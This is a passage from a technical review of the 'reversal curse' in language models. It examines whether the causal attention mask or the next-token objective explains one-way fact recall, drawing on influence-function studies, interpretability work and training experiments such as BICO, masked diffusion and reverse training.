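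They noticed the effect of order by accident. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was" and the completion "George Washington", the most influential passages contained both the office and the name, consistently with the office first. To test this, they invented a fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and computed how much various sentences influenced the model's probability of completing the fact. Reworded sentences kept their influence as long as the name came after the office. When the name came first, the influence dropped considerably but not to zero.

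When Grosse and colleagues deleted the part about Astrobia from the name-first sentence, its remaining influence did not change. The sentence had helped only because it contained the string "Zorald Pfaff", which made that string a little more probable everywhere. The result was the same for an invented fact about a chemical substance.

This is about the closest anyone has come to checking the gradient argument on a large pretrained model, and the result agrees with the argument to within the calculation's sensitivity.

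The effect also appeared in translation. For a prompt that asks for an English passage in Mandarin, nearly all of the 100 most influential training passages gave English first and Mandarin second. Grosse and colleagues report that swapping the two languages cut the influence by at least a factor of ten. In the one example they print in full, the drop was smaller, from 0.116 to 0.030. The Mandarin text alone scored 0.020, so most of the influence left after the swap again came from the mere presence of the target words.

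The evidence from influence functions would be weak on its own. An influence function describes small changes around the finished model, and Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that it could miss a slower, nonlinear kind of learning across word orders. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that the method performed poorly in most of the settings tested, partly because of the approximations that large models require, and partly because a change in a model's parameters need not change its behaviour. Another reason the paper gives, uncertain convergence during fine-tuning, does not apply to the pretrained models here, but the others do. The influence evidence is much more convincing because it agrees with the fine-tuning experiments, which share none of its approximations.

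### Where the look-up takes place

To study how causal models recall facts, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, added random noise to the input vectors of a name so that the model lost the answer, then restored the clean vectors at one position and one layer at a time. Restoring them in the middle layers at the last token of the name did much to bring the answer back, and the feed-forward layers there played a large part. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) describes the sequence of steps. Feed-forward layers first enrich the vector at the last token of the name by adding many attributes of the named entity. Attention at the final position of the prompt, which by then carries the relation, then extracts the requested attribute.

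For "Daphne Barrington directed", this would mean that the vector at "Barrington" comes to contain what the model has stored about her, including the film, and that the film is extracted from that vector at the position of "directed".

That refines the account of what forward training stores and where. In "A r B .", the model predicts B at the position of r. Because r attends to A, the gradient from that prediction also flows back through attention into the layers that process A's position. Training on the forward sentence can therefore store the film under the director's name. To store the director under the film's name, the gradient from a prediction of A would have to reach the layers that process B's position. The causal mask prevents this because a gradient reaches only positions at or before the one that makes the prediction, and the model predicts A before B has appeared.

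In a reverse query, enrichment happens at the last token of the film's title. It adds whatever the model stored under the title during training, which does not include the director. This fits Neel Nanda's point that a look-up keyed on A differs from a look-up keyed on B, since the two start from different tokens and draw on different stored patterns. However, both interpretability papers traced queries that the models could answer. The account of how a reverse query fails is inferred from those successes, and nobody in this line of work seems to have traced a failing reverse query through a large model step by step.

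The closest substitute comes from the small transformers of Zhu and colleagues, where we can read directly how strongly each input token raises the score of every other token. After training on pairs in one order, A raised the score of B more than B raised the score of A. These models have several layers, but their data consist of bare symbols, so they show that the asymmetry can be in the weights, but not that it is in the same place in GPT-3.

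Editing a large model's weights offers a more direct check. Meng and colleagues found a way to change one feed-forward weight matrix so that the model gives a different object when prompted with a given name. An edit could, for instance, make the model answer that Daphne Barrington directed some other film. Berglund and colleagues report that these edits are not bidirectional, so the model would still not name her when asked who directed that other film.

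Meng and colleagues designed the edit to attach a new value to the pattern for a name, so it is unsurprising that it did not also create an entry for the film. But the result still counts against the idea that models answer forward and reverse questions from one shared record, because changing that record should have changed both answers. It does not show that ordinary training stores facts in the same form as an artificial edit.

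*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) draws a different conclusion from the same separation. It conjectures that a transformer fails to connect its representation of an entity it perceives in the input with its representation of the same entity when predicting it. The model would then treat Tom Smith in the question and Tom Smith in the answer almost as two different people. Grosse and colleagues had explained their influence results similarly, by the split between lower and upper layers that Nanda describes. On this view, the causal mask is not the root cause, and a model that represented both roles in a common form might learn to reverse facts with its mask intact. None of the observations so far contradict this view.

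### The mask and the objective occur together

GPT-2, GPT-3 and the Llama models all combine a causal mask with next-token prediction, and the closed models from OpenAI and Google very probably do too. Studies of model internals involve the same combination. Grosse and colleagues computed influences from a next-token loss through masked attention, and the recall studies traced information through networks trained only this way.

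If the mask causes one-way recall, we would expect the zeros after fine-tuning, the success with facts in the prompt, and the drop in influence when the order changes. We would expect the same results if the cause is the training objective, as Kitouni and colleagues argue. *DiffER* (2026) makes a similar objection to the key-value explanation, arguing that evidence almost entirely from models trained to predict the next token can't show whether one-way recall is a general limit on how networks learn relations or a by-product of that training. Observing more models of the same kind would not settle the question.

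## Experiments that give the model two-way attention

To test whether the causal mask is responsible, researchers have to train models in other ways and see which still fail. Lv and colleagues began with GLM, a family of language models that can learn either by next-token prediction or by blank infilling. In blank infilling, a stretch of tokens is removed from the text. The model attends in both directions over the remaining text, then writes the missing stretch from left to right, with a causal mask over the part it is writing. If the gap falls on "Daphne Barrington", the model has to produce her name from words that come later in the sentence.

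Lv and colleagues fine-tuned GLM and Llama models on facts about invented people from Berglund and colleagues, then tested each model on 300 queries per direction. The scores below are exact matches for facts that put the name first, so the model has to give the description in the forward direction and the name in the reverse direction. BICO, used in two of the rows, is their method for giving Llama models something like blank infilling.

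| Model | Fine-tuning method | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-2B | next-token prediction | 69.33% | 0% |
| GLM-2B | blank infilling | 72.00% | 88.00% |
| GLM-10B | next-token prediction | 72.00% | 0% |
| GLM-10B | blank infilling | 63.33% | 74.00% |
| Llama-7B | next-token prediction | 67.33% | 0% |
| Llama-7B | BICO | 69.67% | 68.33% |
| Llama-13B | next-token prediction | 58.67% | 0% |
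| Llama-13B | BICO | 66.00% | 71.67% |

Most reverse scores under blank infilling and BICO are higher than the forward ones because a short name is easier to match exactly than a long description.

GLM scored zero on reversing new facts that it learned by next-token prediction, even though it had practiced using later words to restore earlier ones throughout its pretraining, which used blank infilling. Two-way training apparently doesn't give a model a general ability to reverse facts. Whether the model can reverse a particular fact depends on how it learned that fact.

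### How BICO changes a Llama model

BICO stands for bidirectional causal language model optimization. It changes three parts of the fine-tuning.

It first removes the causal mask, so that the position of "Daphne" can attend to "Journey".

To avoid the unfamiliar forward distances that this creates, BICO treats a later word as if it were an earlier one at the same distance. Llama encodes distance by rotating the query and key vectors, so the score between an attending position m and any other position n becomes

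$$\text{score}(m, n) = (W_q x_m)^{\top} R_{-|m-n|}\, (W_k x_n)$$

where x is the vector at a position, the two W matrices produce the query and the key, and R is the rotation for a given distance. For earlier words this is the ordinary Llama formula.

With this formula, the rotation no longer shows which side a word is on. That may help with reversal, because evidence to the right of a gap, as in training, then looks more like evidence to its left, as in the reverse query. This could ease the difficulty Jeon and colleagues raise about carrying one arrangement over to the other. Lv and colleagues found that learning was slower and the results worse without the altered distances. They attribute this to the unfamiliar positions, which is probably right, but the loss of symmetry could also have contributed.

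The last change is to the loss. BICO replaces 15% of the tokens with a padding token that no position can attend to, and the model has to restore the originals. It predicts each one at the position just before it, as Llama models normally do, and only the replaced tokens count towards the loss. In half of the training steps, BICO uses ordinary next-token prediction instead. Lv and colleagues added these steps because models trained only to restore tokens had trouble ending their answers and produced long, rambling descriptions.

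BICO restores the causal mask for testing. The Llama models then answered about 70% of the reverse queries with the same one-way attention that had produced scores of zero before. This shows that the mask doesn't prevent a model from retrieving a reverse association at query time if training has stored one.

Lv and colleagues also varied the settings on Llama-7B. Reverse accuracy was zero when every step used next-token prediction, and reached around 80% when about a quarter of the steps did. Blanking between 15% and 45% of the tokens gave similar results, and only the extremes of 5% and 55% did worse.

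It is a bit puzzling that raising the blanking rate from 15% to 45% brought no clear gain, because the model hardly needs the film to restore "Daphne" when "Barrington" is visible. Suppose a name has two tokens. With 30 wordings of each fact, ten passes over the data and blanks in half of the steps, the model is trained on about 150 blanked versions of each fact. At a rate of 15%, both tokens are blanked in only three or four of them. At 45%, this happens nine times as often. Either a few complete blanks are enough to teach the association, or the model also learns something from the film when part of the name is visible. Blanking contiguous stretches of tokens instead of scattered ones made no clear difference either.

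### Where BICO fails

Both two-way methods failed almost completely on reverse queries when Lv and colleagues trained models on facts that put the description before the name. These queries give the name and ask for the description. Blank infilling scored 0.07% with GLM-2B and 1.67% with GLM-10B, while BICO scored 1.00% with Llama-7B and 1.33% with Llama-13B. Forward accuracy was 99% or higher in all four cases. BICO raised the probability of the correct description, but not enough to change the answers.

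Lv and colleagues suggest that the models learned from their pretraining that a person has many possible descriptions, and so do not produce the one in the fine-tuning data. This can't be the whole explanation, because a person has just as many possible descriptions when the training text puts the name first, and in that case the same kinds of model produced exact descriptions from names 63% to 72% of the time. Exact matching is also equally strict in both cases.

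The length of the answer may matter more. When 15% of tokens are blanked, a description of a dozen tokens almost never disappears entirely, so the model restores each missing word while seeing most of the description. The query gives it only the name, and it must produce the description from the beginning. GLM removes whole stretches of text, so this would explain its failure less well than BICO's, unless those stretches were usually shorter than a description. Whatever the reason, the models could attend in both directions during training but still recalled these facts in only one direction.

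The gains outside invented biographies were small. Lv and colleagues trained Llama-7B on the solutions of school mathematics problems and then tested it on reversed versions. An ordinary problem might give the number of packs of beef, their weight and the price per pound, and ask for the total. The reversed version gives the total and asks for the number of packs. BICO raised accuracy on the reversed problems from 5.33% to 6.53%, with almost no change on the ordinary ones. The difference is statistically significant, but solving for an unknown is a separate skill, so the test is a poor measure of whether a model can recall stored facts. In another test, Llama-7B was trained on Chinese-to-English examples and then translated 100 phrases from English to Chinese. It got 63% right after next-token training and 69% after BICO. It had got 51% right before training on these examples, so next-token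 training produced a larger gain than BICO added.

BICO changes the attention, the position encoding and the prediction targets at once. Lv and colleagues conclude that the training objective contributes to the reversal curse, but their results would support the same conclusion about one-way attention equally well.

### Predicting any token from any context

Kitouni and colleagues designed their experiments around the prediction targets. They say that a model has the factorization curse if the probability it gives a text depends on the order in which it predicts the tokens. Write σ₀ for the order used in training and σ for some other order. The model has the curse if

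$$\prod_t p(x_{\sigma(t)} \mid x_{\sigma(<t)}) \neq \prod_t p(x_{\sigma_0(t)} \mid x_{\sigma_0(<t)})$$

where σ(t) is the token that comes t-th in the order σ, and σ(<t) stands for the tokens before it in that order. For a text of two tokens, the two sides are p(x₂)·p(x₁|x₂) and p(x₁)·p(x₂|x₁), and next-token prediction trains only the second product.

Their remedy is to blank tokens at a rate drawn afresh each time, anywhere between none and all. On the two-token text, the average loss comes to

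$$L = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log p(x_1) + \log p(x_2)\big] - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log p(x_1 \mid x_2) + \log p(x_2 \mid x_1)\big]$$

The first bracket applies when both tokens are blank, and the second when one of them is visible. The term for x₁ given x₂, which next-token prediction lacks, now has the same weight as the term for x₂ given x₁. With longer texts, the model eventually has to predict any part from any other part. Masked diffusion models train the same way.

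The simplest test is a retrieval task with made-up symbols. The training text pairs each key with a value, always with the key first, and both consist of several tokens that no other pair uses. The model must produce the value from the key in a forward query, and the key from the value in a reverse query. The models trained on all the pairs and some of the queries, so they could learn the query format, and the test used the remaining queries.

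Kitouni and colleagues then tested more realistic text. One dataset contains biographies of 10,000 fictional people, and the reverse task is to give a person's full name from their birth date. WikiReversal, which the researchers built from real Wikipedia passages, keeps only the facts whose subject comes first in the passage. For example, one passage describes Agostino Magliani, an Italian financier, as a native of Laurino. The forward question is where he was born, and the reverse question is who was born in Laurino.

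| Task and query | Next-token prediction | Next-token prediction, with reversed copies | Two-way attention, fixed blanking rate | Two-way attention, random blanking rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, forward | 100% | 100% | 21% | 100% |
| Retrieval, reverse | 0% | 0% | 22% | 100% |
| Biographies, forward | 100% | 100% | 8% | 100% |
| Biographies, reverse | 0% | 0% | 8% | 68% |
| WikiReversal, forward | 14% | not reported | 3.4% | 11% |
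| WikiReversal, reverse | 4.3% | not reported | 2.7% | 7.9% |

The fixed rate is 15% for retrieval and WikiReversal and 40% for the biographies, where a 40% rate did better than a 15% rate. On retrieval, a 40% rate gave 17% forward and 16% in reverse, and an 85% rate gave 27% forward and 28% in reverse.

The last two columns are the most relevant to the causal mask explanation. Both use two-way attention and blanked tokens, differing only in how many tokens the training blanks each time. Changing this raised retrieval from about a fifth of the answers to all of them. Two-way attention with a fixed blanking rate removed the gap between the two directions only because the model was equally bad at both. Berglund and colleagues would not count this as the reversal curse, because their definition requires the forward direction to work.

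The models in the main experiments differed in architecture as well as training, so architecture could explain the differences in their results. The fixed-rate models were built like BERT, the next-token models were GPT-2, and the random-rate models had an encoder and a decoder, one network that processes the visible text and another that produces the answer from it. Kitouni and colleagues report in a footnote that they also ran the encoder-decoder design with all the objectives and found consistent results. They give no figures, but this check makes it much less likely that the retrieval results are due to architecture.

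The footnote doesn't separate the effect of the mask from that of the objective, though. In the shared design, the encoder and decoder both use a causal mask for next-token training and drop it for training on blanks. Comparing the two blanking rates therefore keeps the type of attention the same, but comparing either with next-token prediction changes both the mask and the objective.

Another result suggests that full two-way attention isn't necessary. In permutation language modelling, the model predicts the tokens of a text in a random order, using only the tokens that came earlier in that order. Each pass restricts attention as strictly as a causal mask does, but the order changes between passes, so the model eventually learns to predict each token from every other. This method scored 100% in both directions on the retrieval task and 72% on the reverse biography queries, the latter slightly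 higher than blanking at a random rate. Kitouni and colleagues show that for two tokens the two methods have exactly the same average loss.

The drawback is slower training. On the biographies, forward accuracy reached 100% early, while reverse accuracy was still rising after 20,000 training steps. Predicting any token from any others is harder than predicting the next token, and only a small share of the training examples match any particular reverse query.

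The results on WikiReversal are less encouraging. Random-rate blanking answers 7.9% of reverse questions correctly, nearly twice as many as next-token prediction, but it loses some forward accuracy, and both scores are low. These models had only about 100 million parameters and were trained only on this dataset. Mistral 7B, a much larger pretrained model, reached 21% on forward questions and 5.2% on reverse ones after next-token fine-tuning. Its reverse accuracy was about the same before fine-tuning, so it learned almost nothing in that direction from the passages.

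In a second version of the test, the training questions could include the forward form of a reverse test question, or the reverse form of a forward one, so a model could learn a fact from a question and its answer as well as from the passage. Random-rate blanking scored 66% on forward questions and 46% on reverse questions, compared with 28% and 6.2% for next-token prediction. Short questions with a clear answer seem to be much easier to reverse than facts embedded in a paragraph.

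### Why reversed text and reversed attention fail

The column for reversed copies covers models trained on every text twice, once in the normal order and once with all the tokens reversed. In the reversed copy, the value comes before the key, so the model is trained to predict the key's tokens with the value already in its context. Reverse accuracy still stayed at zero, a result that is easy to misinterpret.

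The reason is the order of tokens within a name, as Kitouni and colleagues had predicted. The next table illustrates this with the Barrington sentence, shortened to "Daphne Barrington directed Journey", and shows what the model can use to predict each half of her name.

| Training text or query | Context for "Daphne" | Context for "Barrington" |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens reversed | Journey, directed, Barrington | Journey, directed |
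| Whole names moved, their tokens kept in order | Journey, directed | Journey, directed, Daphne |
| What a reverse query requires | Journey, directed | Journey, directed, Daphne |

If the training text moves whole names instead of reversing every token, the contexts match those of the query. Kitouni and colleagues report that this trivially solves the retrieval task. When each name is a single token, reversing every token doesn't cause a mismatch, and they note that it can help.

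Moving whole names also has a drawback, because not every relation holds both ways. Kitouni and colleagues tested this with chains of three entities, in which A points to B and B points to C. A model should answer C when asked what B points to, and A when asked what points to B. Models trained on texts with the entities swapped got about half of these questions right and chose the entity on the wrong side 44% of the time. When a marker distinguished the swapped texts from normal ones, accuracy was 100% in both directions. Random-rate blanking also reached 100%, without a marker. The models trained with the marker did have to learn which texts run backwards, but they did so with a causal mask.

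In another footnote, Kitouni and colleagues report changing the attention mask instead of the text, by training models on an equal mix of causal and "anti-causal" sequences. With an anti-causal mask, a position attends only to itself and later positions, and the model predicts the token before it. The models failed in the same way, with results similar to those for reversed text.

This is probably the paper's most direct evidence on the masking argument. During half of the training, the positions of A could attend to B, and the model had to predict tokens of A with B in view. This should have solved the problem if its only cause were that A couldn't attend to B. But an anti-causal mask gives the model exactly the contexts in the first row of the table, where it always has the surname when it predicts "Daphne". The footnote is a single sentence without numbers, so it is weak evidence by itself,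 but it agrees with the detailed results for reversed text.

If A has several tokens, its first token has to be a target in a context that contains B and hides the rest of A, so having A as a target after B is not enough. A fixed blanking rate rarely provides this context for long names, and an anti-causal mask never does. Random-rate blanking provides it regularly, because the rate is sometimes high enough to hide all of A while B happens to remain visible.

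### Masked diffusion models

The experiments of Kitouni and colleagues used mostly small models. In *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2024) pretrained a masked diffusion model with 1.1 billion parameters and fine-tuned it on Berglund and colleagues' facts about invented people. When the queries reversed the training order, the model produced the right name from a description 92% of the time and the right description from a name 37% of the time. (The headings of their results table describe the query, not the order of the training text.) When the queries followed the training order, the scores were 97% for names and 49% for descriptions. GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger, had failed on both kinds of reverse query.

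The 37% is much higher than the scores of blank infilling and BICO, which were both under 2% on the same kind of query. This fits the idea that long answers need training in which the whole answer is sometimes blank, although the models also differ in other ways.

Part of the success comes from a technique used when the model answers. For each candidate answer x and prompt c, the model computes the probability of x with the prompt in view and again with the prompt blanked out, and combines them:

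$$\tilde{p}(x \mid c) \propto \frac{p(x \mid c)^{1+w}}{p(x \mid \text{blank})^{w}}$$

With w at 0.8, the formula favors answers that the prompt makes more probable over answers that are probable whatever the prompt. Suppose the right name has a probability of 0.2 with the description and 0.01 without it, while another name has 0.3 either way. The formula gives the right name a score of about 2.2 and the other name 0.3. This corrects the kind of general preference for certain names that Lampinen and colleagues found in Gemini after fine-tuning. Without the formula, the masked diffusion model scored 85% on names and 28% on descriptions, so the formula helps, but most of the effect comes from training.

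Nie and colleagues also fine-tuned T5, an older encoder-decoder model with 3 billion parameters, whose encoder uses two-way attention. It scored 0% on both kinds of reverse query. They describe its training only briefly, but if the encoder received the first part of each fact (A) and the decoder produced the second (B), then the model was never trained to produce A, and A's tokens could never attend to B. Every version of the masking argument would then predict the 0% score. The result at least shows that having two-way attention somewhere in the network is not enough to make reverse recall work.

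LLaDA is a much larger masked diffusion model, with 8 billion parameters. In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained it from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. They then tested whether it could supply the next or previous line in 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems, without fine-tuning it on the poems.

| Model | Next line | Previous line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 34.3% |
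| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.9% | 38.0% |
| LLaDA 8B | 48.8% | 42.4% |

Nie and colleagues conclude that LLaDA "effectively addresses" the reversal curse. Its gap between forward and backward recall is smaller than the other two models', but mainly because it is much worse at continuing a poem. It recalled the previous line for about 22 more poems than Qwen did, a difference that could be chance. The models also differ in their training data, and nobody controlled how often those data quote the lines out of order. The comparison shows that a large model with two-way attention can have a small gap between the directions, but it is weak evidence that such a model recalls more in reverse than a good causal model does.

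*DiffER* (the 2026 paper that questions the key-value explanation) includes a more controlled test of LLaDA. Its researchers continued the pretraining on 1,513 facts of the form "A's parent is B", with every reversed or reworded version filtered out. They then fine-tuned the model on questions in the same direction, blanking only the answers. The four test questions ask about the same facts:

| Question | Direction | Accuracy |
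|---|---|---|
| Who is A's parent? | forward, wording from training | 92.00% |
| Whose child is A? | forward, new wording | 24.45% |
| Who is B's child? | reverse | 46.73% |
| Whose parent is B? | reverse | 24.92% |

*DiffER* presents this as evidence that diffusion models have the reversal curse too, and they do under Lv and colleagues' looser definition. But the model did better on one of the reverse questions than on a reworded forward question, so order can't account for most of the drop. In another run, the researchers trained the model on "A is whose child?", and it answered "Who is A's parent?" correctly only 6.15% of the time, although the direction and the answer were the same. The final stage of training also taught the model only to produce B from A, which may have weakened whatever it had learned in the other direction.

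*DiffER* attributes about 27% of the errors to names that the model assembled from mismatched pieces. It proposes blanking every token of a name whenever one of them is blanked. In the published comparison, the model trained with the *DiffER* method gained 1.4 points on "Whose parent is B?" and 3.1 points on "Who is B's child?". These gains would probably have been larger if partly visible names were the main obstacle.

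Models trained with two-way attention have scored anywhere from 0% to 100% on reverse queries, depending on which tokens they had to predict, how long the answer was and how the question was worded. Two-way attention therefore doesn't guarantee reverse recall. It isn't necessary either, since moving whole names in the training text produced reverse recall with the causal mask in place. None of these experiments changed only the attention while keeping the prediction targets the same, so they don't show whether two-way attention contributes anything beyond the targets that usually come with it. Coda-Forno and colleagues come closer to answering this by adding such targets to a model that keeps its causal mask.

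## Experiments that separate attention from the prediction target

Coda-Forno and colleagues trained models with and without the causal mask and controlled which words of a fact the models had to restore, which makes their experiments the most direct test of the masking argument so far. When training never blanked the subject, reverse accuracy was 0% with both causal and two-way attention.

### Three training methods and four datasets

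The first training method is ordinary next-token prediction. The second is BERT's, which uses two-way attention and trains the model to fill in random blanks. The third keeps the causal mask but puts a copy of the text with some tokens blanked out, followed by a separator, before the full text. The loss covers only what follows the separator. At test time, this model gets the reverse query without a blanked copy.

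The four datasets all consist of invented facts:

- Simple Reversal has 1,000 entities and 20 relations, and each fact is exactly three tokens long.
- Nonsense consists of Lampinen and colleagues' comparisons of invented words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon".
- Celebrity uses the invented people of Berglund and colleagues.
- Semantic Structure is Lampinen and colleagues' hierarchy of categories with made-up names.

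Each dataset includes some facts in both orders, so that a model can learn that the relations are reversible. The test facts appear in training only in the forward order. Simple Reversal has 19,800 facts in both orders, far more than the 30 that Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3, and uses another 200 for the test. Models trained with next-token prediction still scored near 0% on the reverse queries of all four datasets.

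For Simple Reversal, Coda-Forno and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch. For the others, they fine-tuned BERT-Large (340 million parameters) for two-way attention and Google's Gemma-3 (4 billion parameters) for the two causal methods.

### With and without the subject as a target

The table gives reverse accuracy on the three datasets on which Coda-Forno and colleagues ran the decisive comparison. For the last column, they blanked the relation and the object during training, but never the subject.

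| Dataset | Causal mask, blanked copy first | Two-way attention, random blanks | Either method, subject never blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Reversal | 99.5% | 100% | 0% |
| Nonsense | 16.7% | 60.2% | 0% |
| Celebrity | 45.0% | 86.4% | 0% |

The causal models kept their mask throughout training and testing, so the mask doesn't prevent a model from learning the reverse direction of a fact.

Two-way attention did much better on Nonsense and Celebrity, but those comparisons are between BERT-Large and Gemma-3, which differ in size, pretraining text and pretraining objective. BERT trained with 15% of the tokens blank, while the share for Gemma varied between 5% and 95%. BERT also answers by filling in placeholders, and the number of placeholders can reveal the length of the missing name. On Simple Reversal, where both models started from scratch, the difference was one fact out of 200, but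 both scores were so close to the maximum that a modest advantage for two-way attention would not have shown up.

BERT's 86.4% is higher than one might expect at a blanking rate of 15%, which rarely blanks a whole name. At the same rate, Kitouni and colleagues' small models retrieved only about a fifth of the answers. The amount of training may explain the difference. Coda-Forno and colleagues fine-tuned for 100,000 steps. Even with one text per step and a hundred facts, each fact would come up about 1,000 times, and a two-token name would be completely blank in roughly 20 of those.

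The last column is the most important for the masking argument. The two-way model was trained on "A [blank] B" and "A r [blank]". In the first format, A's position can attend to B in every layer, which is the access said to be missing under a causal mask, but the model still recalled nothing in reverse.

The causal model's 0% is just as informative, though less obviously. One of its training texts was "A [blank] B", then a separator, then "A r B". B comes before the second A, so the model can attend to B when it predicts that A, and the loss includes a term for this prediction. Coda-Forno and colleagues describe the subject as never being a prediction target, which isn't quite true of this text. The model does have to predict A, but it can copy A from before the separator, so it never has to work out A from B while A is hidden.

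A score of zero can also have other causes. The model may have learned a general preference against names that are never targets, as Gemini did in Lampinen and colleagues' test, which would hide any weak link from B to A. If the ban on blanking subjects also covered the facts stated in both orders, the two-way model was never trained to answer a reverse query of any kind. Comparing the probabilities of the right and wrong names, as Berglund and colleagues did, would help distinguish these explanations.

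Coda-Forno and colleagues also ran a test without reversal. They trained a two-way model on "A r B", blanking A and r but never B, and then asked for B given A, the same order as in the training text. The model received B as input at every training step and used it to predict A, but it answered 0% of the queries correctly. Word order can't explain this failure, and neither can a causal mask, because the model had none. In training, the model never had to produce B. The result may also apply to chatbots, because Coda-Forno and colleagues point out that much of their later training computes the loss only on answers, so models may not learn to produce what appears only in the questions.

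### Which parts of a fact need to be blank

On Simple Reversal, Coda-Forno and colleagues also varied which of the three tokens could be blanked during training. With the causal mask, every variant that sometimes blanked A led to some reverse recall, and the others scored 0%. With two-way attention, blanking A alone didn't reliably work, and the only variant that consistently succeeded blanked both A and B.

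So the model with two-way attention needed more supervision than the causal model. Part of the reason could be a difficulty that Jeon and colleagues raise: the evidence for A is on one side of it in training and on the other in the reverse query. The causal model avoids this because it writes A after the separator, so the evidence is on the left both times. This could explain why two-way attention needs additional help, but not why blanking B helps, and Coda-Forno and colleagues don't offer an explanation.

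The result counts against the simplest form of the ordering claim, because both models had to predict A from B but only one reliably learned to answer the reverse query. The arrangement of the evidence, or something else about the training, must also matter.

### One fact, two entries

A model that answers in both directions might store a fact once and read it either way, or it might store two separate entries. To find out which, Coda-Forno and colleagues recorded the activity inside the feed-forward layers at the point where the model gives its answer. They compared the activity for the forward and reverse queries about each fact using cosine distance, which measures how much two vectors differ in direction, and averaged the results over 20 facts.

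Some distance between the two queries is unavoidable because one leads to B and the other to A. Queries about other facts also have different answers, so they provide a baseline. If the model stored each fact as a single record, the two queries about it should be unusually close by comparison. They were far apart under both training methods, and in the two-way model the reverse query was about as far from the forward query as a query about an unrelated fact was.

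Two distant vectors could still be related in a regular way. In some models, the step from "man" to "king" is roughly the same as the step from "woman" to "queen", and there might also be a consistent step from a fact to its reverse. Coda-Forno and colleagues subtracted the vector for the reverse query from the vector for the forward query, then trained a linear classifier to distinguish the result from the difference between the vectors for two separate facts. For the causal model, the classifier could not distinguish reversals from steps to unrelated facts or to facts with the same relation. For the two-way model, it mainly confused reversals with steps to other facts about the same subject.

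These results are consistent with two entries, one for each direction, but don't prove it, because a linear classifier would miss a regular but nonlinear relationship. Coda-Forno and colleagues also contradict themselves on how the entries are organised. They say the causal model groups facts more strongly by subject when they describe the distances, but in their discussion they say the two-way model does.

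They also checked whether the models had merely learned that A and B belong together. If so, a model should also produce A in the wrong frame. For example, after training that "femp" are more dangerous than "glon", it should answer "femp" when asked what "glon" are more dangerous than. The models never did this. The test is convincing for Nonsense but weaker for Simple Reversal, where every entity has an object for every relation, so the wrong frame probably had a correct answer that the model had already learned.

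If the two directions of a fact are stored as separate entries, removing the causal mask doesn't make a one-way record work in both directions. The model with two-way attention seems to have learned the reverse direction as a second fact, just as the causal model did.

### Masked fine-tuning of larger causal models

The method with the blanked copy comes from Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs*. They call it masked fine-tuning, after the blanks. They applied it to four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and compared these with LLaDA, the masked diffusion model with two-way attention.

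The table shows reverse accuracy for the models with 8 billion parameters. The first two columns use Berglund and colleagues' invented people. In the third, the model must name a person given three details from an invented biography. The last uses 94 Wikipedia articles about events of 2025.

| Model and training | Name from description | Description from name | Name from biography | Recent events |
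|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, next-token prediction | 0.0% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 28.2% |
| Llama, next-token prediction, with paraphrases in the same order | 0.4% | 7.1% | 0.1% | 39.6% |
| Llama, blanked copy first | 94.9% | 92.3% | 59.8% | 93.0% |
| LLaDA, random blanks | 91.3% | 79.0% | 69.6% | 77.8% |

The scoring is lenient, since accuracy is the share of words in the correct answer that appear in the model's answer. "Barrington" alone would earn half the points. Pan and colleagues also report each model's results from the point in training where its average test score was highest. Neither choice explains a rise from zero to more than 90%.

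The other three causal models scored between 89.7% and 93.2% on names from descriptions, so causal models can exceed Gemma's 45.0% on the same invented people, even allowing for the different scoring. The second column is also notable because Lv and colleagues' BICO had scored only about 1% on exact matches when models gave a description from a name. Blanking up to 95% of the text often hides an entire description, while blanking 15%, as BICO does, almost never does.

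Llama did better than LLaDA in three of the four columns. The two models had different pretraining, so this doesn't show that a causal mask is an advantage. But if two-way attention by itself greatly improved reverse recall, LLaDA would probably have done better than Llama.

Pan and colleagues also ran two controls that show what the blanked copy contributes. In one they replaced the copy with random tokens, and in the other they left it complete.

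| What precedes the full text | Is B in view when the model predicts A? | Is A in view already? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | no | no | no better than ordinary next-token training |
| A complete copy | yes | yes | learns nothing, in either direction |
| A copy with random blanks | often | often not | high accuracy in both directions |

Random tokens keep the prediction target but remove the evidence for it, while a complete copy includes both the evidence and the answer. The model learns to reverse the fact only when B is visible and A is hidden. Blanking a fixed half or three quarters of the text worked as well as blanking a varying share, probably because both fixed rates hide much of the text but leave some clues.

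Paraphrases that kept the original order raised Llama's forward accuracy on name-first facts from 37.4% to 91.0% but barely improved its accuracy on the reverse queries. For the Wikipedia articles, Pan and colleagues also wrote paraphrases that changed the order of the information. These raised ordinary Llama's reverse accuracy from 39.6% to 62.8% without a change to the mask or the objective. The blanked copy gives better results without rewriting, but each training step takes about twice as much computation because the text appears twice.

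### Reversed text under a causal mask

An earlier method, described by Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, changed only the text. They trained models on every text twice, once as written and once in reverse, using ordinary next-token prediction both times. They compared several ways of reversing the text. One version reversed the word order, and another did the same but kept each name intact. A third cut the text into segments of random length and reversed the order of the segments, but not the words within them.

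The first experiment used 10,000 pairs of made-up entities. Half of the pairs appeared in both orders, and the test covered the reverse of the other half.

| Training | Two-word names | Three-word names | Five-word names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Words reversed | 95.8% | 16.9% | 2.0% |
| Names kept intact | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random segments of up to 2 words | 100% | 98.4% | 22.7% |
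| Random segments of up to 5 words | 100% | 100% | 100% |

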